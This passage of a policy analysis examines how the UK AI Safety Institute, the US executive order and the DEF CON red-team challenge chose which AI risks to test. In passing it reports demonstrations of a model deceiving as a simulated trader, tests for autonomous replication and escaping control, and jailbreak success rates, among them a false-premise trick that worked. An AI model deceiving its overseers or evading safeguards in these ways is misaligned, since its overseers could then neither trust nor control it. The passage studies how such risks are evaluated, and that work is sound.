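This was among the better-designed experiments at Bletchley, because it had a built-in comparison and held everything else constant. However, AISI did not name the model and gave no result for sex, though it had varied that too. It published only one profile, so readers cannot tell whether the French-and-history teenager was typical or the most striking case in the set. The experiment also tested only the model's advice, not whether a real teenager would follow it and earn less as a result.

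Clifford used the result to defend the government before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said the government had covered bias, "contrary to reports about us excluding this topic", and described a model giving less ambitious advice to someone who seemed working class. When asked whether unacceptable bias by an AI was a safety risk, he said he thought it was.

### Whose tests they were

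AISI named outside partners for the autonomy demonstrations and the comparison with cyber experts, but none for the bias tests, the microbiology questions or the comparison with web search. Mian told MPs that before the summit, officials had been "definitely relying" on expertise from quite a small set of other organisations, some of which were themselves small.

For autonomy this is what the supply explanation predicts, since METR, Apollo and Redwood all belong to the safety community on the narrowest count.

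One of them, Apollo Research, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 4 October, that it had "a while back" suggested summit activities to the Taskforce, including demonstrations of significant AI risks. It wanted delegates to understand what experts had identified as extreme risks, which Apollo thought were strategic deception, biological risks and the security of AI systems, including ways around their guardrails. It also wanted them to understand how risks change as models grow. Four weeks later, the Taskforce showed work on deception, microbiology, guardrails and the pace of progress. Of the Taskforce's four announced areas, only societal harm has no counterpart in Apollo's list.

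This striking match does not prove that Apollo set the programme. Apollo did not report that the Taskforce had accepted its suggestions, and anyone planning an AI safety summit that autumn might have written a similar list. The government had also been paying for cyber evaluations since July. Apollo had proposed that each evaluator present its own findings, but the BBC reported that members of the Taskforce gave the insider-trading demonstration.

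The bias tests fit the supply explanation less well. If the government could test only what its partners brought, it would have needed a partner to test for bias, but it did so without one. For the image experiment, AISI could use a method that Bianchi and colleagues had already published, without bringing in the researchers themselves. The ethics community's work was therefore usable at short notice. The microbiology questions also complicate the supply explanation, because AISI used its own staff to build that test for a catastrophic risk.

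But "its own staff" may have included Siddarth and Huang, who were on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project. Huang writes on her personal website that she was on AISI's founding team and helped start its Societal Impacts team. The Collective Intelligence Project lists Siddarth as AISI's former lead on AI and democracy. Both therefore held positions at AISI in the area that the bias tests belonged to.

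Neither source says who ran those tests. AISI credited the microbiology work to its "in-house research team" but wrote only that it had studied bias. That difference may be an accident of drafting. The secondees, Siddarth and Huang, were the only people the Taskforce had publicly assigned to social evaluations early enough to build an experiment for the Bletchley summit. The Taskforce announced Chowdhury's appointment only two days before the summit, and Summerfield's came later. At least one of the secondees therefore probably worked on the experiment.

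If secondees helped run the bias tests, the tests support the supply explanation. Britain would have tested for bias because it had brought in two people who wanted social evaluations, much as it tested for replication because it had brought in METR. If ordinary staff did the work alone, the tests count against that explanation, because they show that AISI could study a societal harm whenever it chose. Either way, two secondees at most, or a few staff, produced a controlled experiment within months, so it is harder to blame a shortage of experts for the later absence of similar work.

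### How the societal agenda changed after Bletchley

At the summit, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the priorities for AISI's early evaluations. Under societal impacts, it listed psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, effects on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. Some of these tests would take place after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports. The department also suggested that AISI might develop ways to check training data for bias.

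Three months later, the description left out most of those items. The AI Safety Institute now planned to study how interacting with AI affects people and which tasks they use it for, with a focus on psychological and epistemic effects. It would build on the bias tests already completed with studies of realistic behaviour. The description did not mention privacy or systemic discrimination by name.

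Psychological effects had also been on the November list, so AISI was choosing from its existing agenda rather than replacing it. It also narrowed the security agenda. In November the department had included persuasion, large-scale disinformation and weapons acquisition among the dual-use capabilities to test, but in February AISI limited its misuse work to cyberattacks and to chemistry and biology. It moved persuasion to the workstream on autonomous systems and dropped disinformation, even though the fake social-media persona had been one of the summit's examples.

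There was a decent scientific reason to move from bias prompts to studies of users, which Ibrahim, Huang (the same Huang mentioned earlier) and colleagues set out in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024). They argue that most evaluations look at one answer at a time, so they can miss harms that emerge only after several turns or build up over a long conversation in which every reply looks harmless. Standard tests also assume that all users are alike, and they record what the model says without measuring what happens to the person. For example, detecting racial bias in a model does not show whether the model changes anyone's decisions in a high-stakes setting.

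That objection applies to the career test, which showed that a model gave different advice to richer and poorer teenagers but did not show what the teenagers did next.

The argument is persuasive as a reason to study people instead of prompts, but it doesn't explain why AISI should study loneliness or false beliefs instead of discrimination. That choice of subject was a separate decision, and it has no published justification. AISI could have asked real teenagers to talk to the model and checked whether those from poorer homes lowered their ambitions. Ibrahim and colleagues complain that tests don't account for differences between groups, and they cite research in which models responded more toxically to African American English than to standard American English. To save money, they also suggest that testers turn a finding into a quick automated test once experiments with people have linked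 a model's behaviour to a human effect.

The change also slowed AISI's societal work. A prompt test takes little time, whereas research on human participants needs recruitment, ethical review and data protection, and in February AISI was still setting up the last two. The slower method made it likely that AISI's first published results would include none from its societal work.

### The first published results

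The AI Safety Institute (AISI) published those results on 20 May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five publicly available language models from major companies in four subjects, and it used colours in place of the models' names to keep them anonymous.

To test models' cyberattack skills, AISI gave them puzzles in which they had to solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text. The best models solved more than half of the 83 puzzles for secondary-school students but made little progress on the 12 for university students. Those puzzles were public, so the models might have seen the answers in training. AISI therefore wrote ten more of its own and got comparable scores.

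The chemistry and biology test had grown from 101 questions to more than 600, all private and written by experts. This time AISI compared the models with specialists who had doctorates or relevant work experience and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the specialists. The comparison involved very few people. Two experts answered the basic biology questions, three answered each of the chemistry and laboratory-automation sets, and eleven shared the advanced biology questions.

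AISI tested models as agents by giving them software tasks to complete without supervision. The two strongest models finished 20–40% of the tasks that would take a skilled engineer under an hour and none of those that could take more than four hours. AISI also tested safeguards and found that all the models it reported on were highly vulnerable to basic attacks.

The sources of these tests had shifted since Bletchley. For cyber, AISI drew on student competitions from Carnegie Mellon and New York University and did not mention Trail of Bits' scheme. For agents, some of the short tasks and all but one of the long ones came from METR. AISI's own staff now ran the test, but METR's idea of what an agent should be able to do still shaped it. The government depended on the safety community earlier and longer for autonomy than for any other area.

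AISI published nothing on bias, privacy or psychological effects. It acknowledged that ordinary users might experience harms its tests could not capture, and said that research into the direct impact on users was important and already under way.

The table follows each risk from the November priorities to the May results.

| Risk | Promised, November 2023 | Demonstrated at Bletchley | On the agenda, February 2024 | Model results published, May 2024 |
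|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Yes | Microbiology questions | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Comparison with experts | Yes | Yes |
| Weak safeguards | Yes | Faculty's work | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous action | Yes | Phishing agent | Yes | Software tasks only, none on self-copying |
| Deceiving people | Yes | Simulated trader | Yes | No |
| AI that builds more capable AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
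| Disinformation | Yes | Fake persona | Not named | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Image and career tests | As earlier work to build on | No |
| Psychological effects | Yes | No | Yes, a particular focus | No |
| Privacy harms | Yes | No | Not named | No |
| Effects on democracy and trust | Yes | No | Partly, as effects on belief | No |

The largest gaps are in the societal rows, but several catastrophic risks are also missing from what AISI published. AISI had promised detailed assessments of autonomous replication but published only scores for tasks such as repairing a Linux machine. It reported nothing new on deception. Most of the tests with published results had clear right answers, so a computer could mark them with little or no help.

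Bias is the exception to that pattern. The career test already existed, produced simple percentages and worked on models that anyone could use. AISI had five such models to test in April 2024. Running the career test on them would have required few resources and shown the public the direction of any bias in the newest models. Neither a shortage of evaluators nor difficulty of scoring explains why AISI did not do this. AISI may have decided that the test was too crude to repeat, or that security mattered more. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* quotes a statement accompanying the results that described the ambition as better evaluations "with an emphasis on national security-related risks".

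AISI (now the AI Security Institute) may also have run such tests without publishing the results. Its published record is incomplete. It called the May figures a subset of its results, and had earlier said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. In its fourth progress report, AISI disclosed that it had already tested one frontier model before release, but did not publish what it found. Later in 2024, it repeated that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. Ududec (2024), in *Update from UK Gov's AI Safety Institute*, a conference talk by a member of AISI's staff, listed societal impacts among the first evaluations the team had built, alongside dangerous capabilities, safeguards and agents, so there was probably more societal testing than the public saw.

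A count of published tests cannot show the true balance of AISI's work. Secrecy should, however, hide more security results than societal ones, because instructions for an attack are more sensitive than a model's careers advice. When the fourth progress report described the April exercise, it listed the areas in which AISI had run tests, not just those in which it had published them: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems.

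## Political, corporate and security pressures towards the same risks

For the most part, British officials were already naming biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control as risks before the Frontier AI Taskforce took on its partners, as would be expected if political demand explains what Britain tested. But the timing fits that explanation better for cyberattack than for loss of control, and it doesn't show who had alarmed the officials.

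### From adoption to safety in eight weeks

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper the UK government published on 29 March 2023, illustrates the dangers of AI with six invented cases. Five are fairly everyday: deepfake pornography, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, a lender's model that offers people different terms by race or gender, home devices that record conversations, and disinformation. The sixth is cyberattack, which language models could make easier for hackers with little skill. Much later, in a box about a proposed central team for monitoring risk, the government mentioned "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work) and AI biosecurity risks.

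A government document had therefore mentioned all three catastrophic subjects five months before the Taskforce listed its first partners on 7 September. But the document gave bias much more weight than artificial general intelligence. It included a worked example of bias and placed it under fairness, a principle that regulators were supposed to apply. Artificial general intelligence had half a sentence, and the government proposed only to monitor it.

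When ministers gave the Taskforce £100 million on 24 April, its original goals were AI capability under British control, wider use of AI in business and better public services, with the first public-service pilots due within six months. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* mentions safety and reliability mainly as conditions for public trust, and names no biological, cyber or loss-of-control risk.

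The tone had changed a month later, when Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street on 24 May. According to the joint statement published by the UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and the three men agreed to work with the Taskforce. TIME later reported that Sunak had surprised them by raising the risks himself, and that each agreed to let the government test models before release.

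The best-known warning of the year came on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. All three company heads signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. TIME's sources remembered Sunak asking the company heads at the May meeting why they had signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it early, or the sources may have merged two memories. In either case, the joint statement from the meeting shows that existential threats were already under discussion, so the 30 May publication cannot have introduced them.

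Sunak later used the warning. The Independent reported that in June he told Sky News that AI's creators had compared its risks to nuclear war and pandemics, and that this was why he had been bringing the companies together. On 12 June he announced that the companies had promised access to their models. Six days later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before the autumn summit as a key focus of the Taskforce, and said the access would help it build "better evaluations".

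So in eight weeks, the emphasis of the Taskforce had moved from adoption to safety. By 18 June the government had a chair for it, a promise of access and a summit to prepare for, but it had not announced a single outside evaluator. This is hard to square with a strong version of the supply explanation, in which evaluators turned up with their tests and ministers then discovered a concern to match. The decision to test came first, at least in public. (Private conversations may well have started earlier than the announcements.)

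The link between political demand and a test is clearest for cyberattack, which the white paper raised in March. The contract with Trail of Bits began on 24 July. Politicians also feared loss of control, but there was no obvious way to test for it. Concern about "existential threats" could have led to work on military AI, on the security of the companies' laboratories, or on nothing measurable. Political demand can explain why the government wanted some test for loss of control, but not why it got ARC Evals' test of autonomous replication.

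### What the companies agreed to

Sunak announced a promise of "early or priority access", but the government and the companies had negotiated those words without settling what they meant. TIME described a small team inside Downing Street trying to work out whether the companies would hand over their models' weights, and whether the government could run the models on its own secure computers to test them for information about nuclear secrets or dangerous bioweapons.

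Those questions suggest an interest in security risks, since testing whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to poorer teenagers doesn't require a secure government computer. If TIME's account is right, people around the prime minister were already thinking about classified weapons knowledge in the summer of 2023, which supports the demand explanation for biology as well as for cyber.

The government asked for the weights and the companies refused to consider it. The weights were their most valuable property, they had spent heavily on keeping them from hostile states, and giving them to Britain would have invited the same demand from other governments. Officials then realised they could do their planned testing through a chat interface. They dropped the request, which some privately admitted had been a mistake. In September Hogarth was still telling the public that the companies had promised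 "deep model access", which implied more access than the wording the government had announced in June.

The remaining danger was that if the Taskforce tested models on a company's computers, the company could see the questions and might adjust the model to pass. Under the compromise TIME described, the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models.

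They used stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained that a tester could ask about a harmless virus, because a model that can give detailed experimental advice on that virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This is a reasonable measure of general laboratory skill, but a less good measure of what a released model would tell a bad actor. A company may have trained the model to refuse questions about the dangerous virus, or removed material about it from the training data, in which case the stand-in would overstate the risk.

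The interface works well for bias tests but rather badly for tests of catastrophic risks such as hidden deception and worst-case misuse, where testers might want to inspect a model's internal workings or retrain it to stop refusing. The ban on classified inputs also mainly restricted national-security tests. Up to this point, voluntary access limited the depth of testing, especially for the risks the government cared most about.

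The timing of the tests did favour some risks over others. The companies promised access before release, when a model has no users to study. Testers can ask it about viruses at that stage, but they can't observe whether it makes people lonelier or whether employers use it to reject qualified applicants. Usage data, incident reports and training data are useful for studying those harms, and the companies hold all three. The government mentioned them when it launched AISI, but early access to a model does not provide them. A programme built around pre-deployment testing will therefore lean towards capabilities, even if everyone involved cares equally about all the risks.

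The kind of bias AISI tested at Bletchley is an exception, because it shows up in the model's answers before release. The access terms therefore don't explain why it is missing from the May 2024 results.

Officials may also have avoided subjects that would embarrass the companies. TIME reported that they prioritised staying on good terms with the companies to avoid losing access, and Irving made a similar point about any "purely voluntary regime". A company would presumably mind a warning about future models less than evidence that its current product discriminates. However, there is no record of a company objecting to a bias test, and because the companies agreed to keep no logs, they would have had trouble monitoring what the tests covered. By late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart were also reporting that testers could "routinely" get round the safeguards on a named Anthropic model,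 which must have been unwelcome to the company.

Critics have also pointed to personal ties. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a briefing by a campaign group, notes that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company co-founded by Matt Clifford. Clifford had advised on the Taskforce's development since April and later represented Sunak on the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, so the department accepted that a chair might profit from safety testing as well as from AI. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, records that Sunak applied in 2025 to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. None of this shows that anyone chose a test to please a company, and a job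 Sunak sought two years later is poor evidence of his motives in 2023. But the ties make it harder to treat political and corporate demand as separate.

### Security officials and the scope of the summit

Security officials had their own reasons to worry about some of these risks. GCHQ, whose director sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, works on cyber threats regardless of any concern about superintelligence. In September a minister told the UK Parliament that the name Frontier AI Taskforce referred to systems that could threaten "public safety and global security". The following month the government published a paper on AI risk that drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Those assessments, especially their dates, would be valuable evidence of where the demand for biological tests came from.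 If the agencies were warning about AI and biological weapons in 2022, that demand owed little to anyone the Taskforce hired.

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing harms of any kind, including psychological and economic ones, to anyone from an individual to the whole world. But it said the summit would concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological attacks or cyberattacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It considered misinformation, bias and mass automation "best addressed" by existing international processes and by each country's own policies.

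Diplomacy probably influenced this choice. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that officials justified the narrow scope by pointing to the G7, the OECD and other bodies that already dealt with different aspects of AI or had mainly rich countries as members. Britain wanted China to attend. CSIS thought agreement on biological weapons should be fairly easy to reach because a treaty already bans them. It also noted that discussion of cyberattacks seemed limited to non-state actors, although American officials were very worried about China. A host that wanted a new, serious subject acceptable to both Washington and Beijing could have chosen terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI without any prompting from the safety community.

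The claim that other forums were handling other harms is weaker than it sounds. At home, the government pointed to the work announced in its March white paper, but had admitted there that some regulators had "limited capacity and access to AI expertise", and that large language models were unlikely to fall within any one regulator's remit. Abroad, the processes it listed mainly produced principles, codes and a draft treaty. Agreeing on rules about bias in these forums was different from having people who could test a new model for it.

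The government made this argument about the agenda of a two-day meeting, and never said that its testers should ignore bias. When Sunak announced AISI on 26 October, he promised that it would examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, Computer Weekly reported. Unless that promise was mostly for show, he wanted bias tested, which makes it somewhat harder to reconcile the demand explanation with what followed.

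The UK government's October 2023 paper on AI risk, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, gives about three pages each to societal harms, misuse and loss of control, but it is much less certain about the last two than about bias, one of the societal harms. It treats bias as an established problem. Models reproduce and magnify prejudice in their training data, and deleting race or gender from the data generally fails because a model can infer them from names and places. According to the paper, it was unclear whether models gave any more help with biological weapons than a web search, because studies had not controlled for that. The paper describes catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

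The paper was not official policy, and its outside reviewers came from both research communities. They included Bengio, Paul Christiano, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Irene Solaiman, who studies the social impact of AI systems. Even so, the section on bias ends in the language of AI safety, calling discrimination "a kind of alignment problem" because the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. That description fits a hiring model that picks up a prejudice by accident better than one that harms applicants while giving an employer exactly the cheap, fast screening it paid for.

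The October paper also lists autonomous replication, along with manipulation and hacking, as an ability that could help a system escape control, and says that no current system could replicate autonomously. The white paper, published seven months earlier, had mentioned only "existential risks", with no mechanism. In between, the Taskforce had taken on ARC Evals as a partner and Christiano as an adviser. This is what one would expect if the outsiders turned a broad official worry into a specific one, but an official could just as easily have picked up the term from OpenAI's GPT-4 safety document, published in March.

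At Bletchley, the four roundtables on risk covered the same four areas as the Taskforce's demonstrations. Participants in the roundtable on AI's effects on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, made the most pointed request about testing. According to the UK government's summary, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they wanted better technical evaluations that "include societal metrics", account for how people really use a model, and continue over time. The group on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk.

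The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", but also reports that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency. AISI could have cited the summit in support of almost any balance of tests. These priorities were too general to determine what should be tested, which left more of that decision to whoever designed the experiments.

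### Who had persuaded the politicians

So far the timeline favours political demand as the explanation, at least for the decision to test and the choice of cyber. But the safety community had also been trying to influence politicians. If its members frightened the prime minister in May and supplied his evaluators in September, the tests would look like a result of political demand, even though the same community had contributed to both the fear and the tests. Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause makes it hard to tell how much one thing contributed to another.

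The extinction statement is the clearest example. The Center for AI Safety organised it in May, Sunak cited it in June, and the Taskforce named the Center as a partner in September. In October, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*, Sunak said he agreed with the experts behind the statement and quoted it at a press conference. Bengio, who had signed it, was by then advising the Taskforce, and at the summit the government chose him to lead an international report on the science of AI safety.

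The influence may go back further. Several years earlier Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, had urged Parliament to prepare for extreme risks. His *Written evidence (RSK0033)* put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six and named unaligned artificial general intelligence among the causes. The white paper later gave that subject half a sentence, and CSER's *Response AI regulation white paper* quotes a Cambridge existential-risk researcher welcoming the line and looking forward to advising the government on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, also praised parts of the white paper in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) and observed that worry about large-scale risks had grown since March. These documents show that the community was lobbying and liked the result,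 but not that it wrote the line.

Company staff were a third route by which safety researchers' ideas could reach government, because the AI companies and the safety community shared people and money. Byline Times reported that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, while Christiano was advising the funder and working for the company. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, later advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. The people who warned Sunak about extreme risks in May ran AI companies, so their warnings look like corporate demand, but Altman and Amodei may have been repeating ideas from safety researchers, some of them on their own staff.

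GCHQ would have worried about cyberattacks without the AI safety community, and Sunak's openly expressed wish to lead the world on something didn't depend on that community's ideas. These other pressures make the community's influence harder to isolate, though the problem can be overstated. They don't make that influence illegitimate, since persuading a minister in public is an ordinary part of politics, but they do mean that two claims need separate evidence. It is fairly easy to believe that the safety community influenced British testing, given how often Sunak repeated its best-known sentence. The narrower claim is that it gained further influence by lending evaluators, beyond what it had already won by argument, and so far only the tests of autonomy support this well.

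### Records that could separate the explanations

Internal records could settle more of this than public statements can. The most useful records would show whether officials chose a risk before or after they met the people who tested for it.

| Record | Finding that would favour demand | Finding that would favour supply |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings and minutes for the meeting of 24 May 2023 | Security officials or ministers raised the risks from their own assessments | Officials relied on work by future partners |
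| Drafts of the Taskforce's research plan, June to August 2023 | Tests of autonomy appear before talks with ARC Evals | They appear only after those talks |
| Specifications behind the contracts | Officials described the task, then looked for a supplier | The supplier proposed the task |
| Offers of help that officials declined | Specialists in bias offered tests and officials said no | No such specialists came forward |

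The access agreements would show whether any company had limited testing to particular subjects. Early drafts of the white paper, and the comments on them, might show who suggested the line about artificial general intelligence, and so whether the safety community had shaped political demand before the Taskforce had any staff.

The published contracts cover the commercial suppliers in some detail, but not the 2023 partnerships with ARC Evals, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Information about these partnerships is needed most, because the three organisations' tests of autonomy and deception are the most likely cases of outside evaluators influencing what governments tested.

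## The United States and Singapore: different lenders, different tests

The United States and Singapore are useful comparisons with Britain. The United States was dealing with the same companies in the same months, and Singapore ran a large test of language models a year later. Both had outside help, partly from different organisations. If the supply explanation holds, their tests should differ from Britain's in ways that match their evaluators' interests.

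### What American companies had to report

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. These included security testing by independent experts, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a post by an official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The testing depended on the companies' goodwill, as did the access Britain had secured a month earlier.

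President Biden added a legal duty to report on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The duty applied to developers of what the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls a "dual-use foundation model". To count as one, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), broad training data and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

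- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

A model with safeguards still counted if it had the underlying ability. All three examples were subjects Britain's Taskforce was working on that autumn.

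Companies building such a model had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on the red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but they did not have to run such tests.

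An interim threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training determined which models were covered. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, though these models also tend to be much smaller.

Bias was not on the interim list. NIST could have added it later, because the order's definition of red-teaming included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". But the order required NIST's guidance on measuring AI capabilities to focus on those that could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the examples. It also gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. The department had to consult outside evaluators and use "existing solutions where possible", so the US government also expected to borrow tests.

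### The same order on discrimination

Biden's order dealt with discrimination at length, mostly in other sections. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime forecasting. The health department had to plan for the algorithms that states use to run public benefits, including regular checks for unjust denials. The labour department had to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors. Two financial regulators were "encouraged to consider" requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for bias.

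The most practical provision covered the government's own use of AI. The order gave the White House budget office 150 days to write rules for federal agencies, and the office published them in March 2024. For uses that affected people's rights or safety, the order called for minimum practices such as measuring and reducing discrimination, monitoring the system once it was running, and letting people have a human reconsider a decision against them. National security systems were exempt.

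The Biden administration covered catastrophic and present-day harms in one document, but it looked for weapons risks and loss of control in the model itself and for discrimination in how the model was used. There is a good argument for this, because a model can discriminate when it ranks job applicants in ways it cannot when it summarises a meeting. Testers therefore need to know what people will use it for.

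But the rules for agencies did not cover commercial chatbots that the public used directly, and the reporting rules had no counterpart to Britain's career test. The American government's demands on frontier developers emphasized catastrophic capabilities about as much as Britain's did, even though the United States had a stronger record of treating bias as a safety problem.

### RAND's part in the drafting

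Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, the British Taskforce's partner on biological misuse, had also contributed to the American order. Its evidence was an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Best of AI's summary of the story.

Nobody seems to dispute that RAND gave advice. In a September 2024 letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped with the drafting, and that a RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND also said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023)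 quotes a spokesman who described RAND's purpose as researching important topics and sharing the results.

It is less clear how much of the order RAND wrote. According to Cruz, Politico reported that a senior RAND scientist and his colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duties. Cruz also claimed that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The timing weakens that overlap as evidence of RAND's influence, because Alstott testified only about six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials may already have settled much of the text.

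The more serious allegation is that RAND brought its own agenda. An AI researcher interviewed by Politico, and quoted by the partisan outlet Liberty Nation, distinguished between helping the White House carry out "its own priorities" and being the "initial recommender" of key provisions. The researcher thought RAND had recommended the provisions and had become an "influence operation". It is not clear whether RAND worded rules that officials already wanted or suggested rules they had not thought of.

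RAND's funding doesn't settle the matter either. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for fellowships and research, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists the uses of the second gift as a policy training programme, a graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a fund to inform policymakers about emerging technology. The list doesn't mention the order, though the fund's purpose is broad enough to cover advice on it.

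Matheny had also held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he used a law on temporary staff exchanges to bring in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University to work on AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all the funding for the Georgetown centre where both men had worked. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff.

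Similar arrangements extended beyond the White House. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised another Politico investigation, which found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows to work on policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The safety community's clearest influence in Washington in 2023 was therefore over what companies had to disclose, whereas in London it had people running the tests.

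Some of the White House's worry came from sources other than RAND. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of Biden's AI strategy, had begun to think in spring 2023 that the public was not alarmed enough. He invited in Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues. These outsiders also informed what the White House asked for, but Harris's background was in the ethics of consumer technology.

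Cruz's own complaint shows that the order covered much else. He thought it paid too much attention to the harms that critics of the safety community say such policies neglect. His letter described NIST's standards as "woke" and the order as a plan to control speech. One of his footnotes cites Chen's essay on the "siren song" of AI safety, though Chen's concern was nearly the opposite. IT Brew (2024) reported that in July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give NIST's new AI safety institute a legal basis. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at AI Executive Order* reported that Cruz had attached an amendment to cut back federal action against bias and discrimination.

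### Thousands of testers in Las Vegas

The American government also backed a different kind of test. In August 2023, a month before Britain's Taskforce named its first partners, 2,244 people at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas tried for two and a half days to make chatbots produce outputs they shouldn't. Three non-governmental groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, ran the event. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the non-profit Humane Intelligence, took a post with the British Taskforce that October.

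The White House had announced the event in May. According to Mislove, OSTP helped design the challenge, and the organisers based it on the risks in two government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

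*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported that each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks in four categories: factual accuracy, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. Not all participants were professional hackers, and some came from community colleges and local organisations. In *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers*, Shivaram (2023) described Kelsey Davis, who runs a technology company in Tulsa, as elated when a chatbot produced blatant racism, because the aim was to find it.

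Contestants submitted 2,702 results for judging. ITPro Today reported these success rates:

| What contestants tried to get from a chatbot | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False claims about geography | 61% |
| False claims about the law | 45% |
| Praise for a minority group but not for a majority group, and similar "overcorrection" | 40% |
| A statement that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
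| An excuse for a human rights violation | 20% |

The models were therefore better at refusing open bigotry than at getting facts right. Well-known tricks worked poorly, and telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Including a false claim in an ordinary question worked better. Asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affects its economy, one chatbot praised Qatar's iron ore, although the country is not a significant producer.

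OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reports the organisers' conclusion that ordinary users can lead a chatbot into giving a biased or agreeable answer without meaning to. They do this by telling it about themselves and their views, much as a hacker might to manipulate it.

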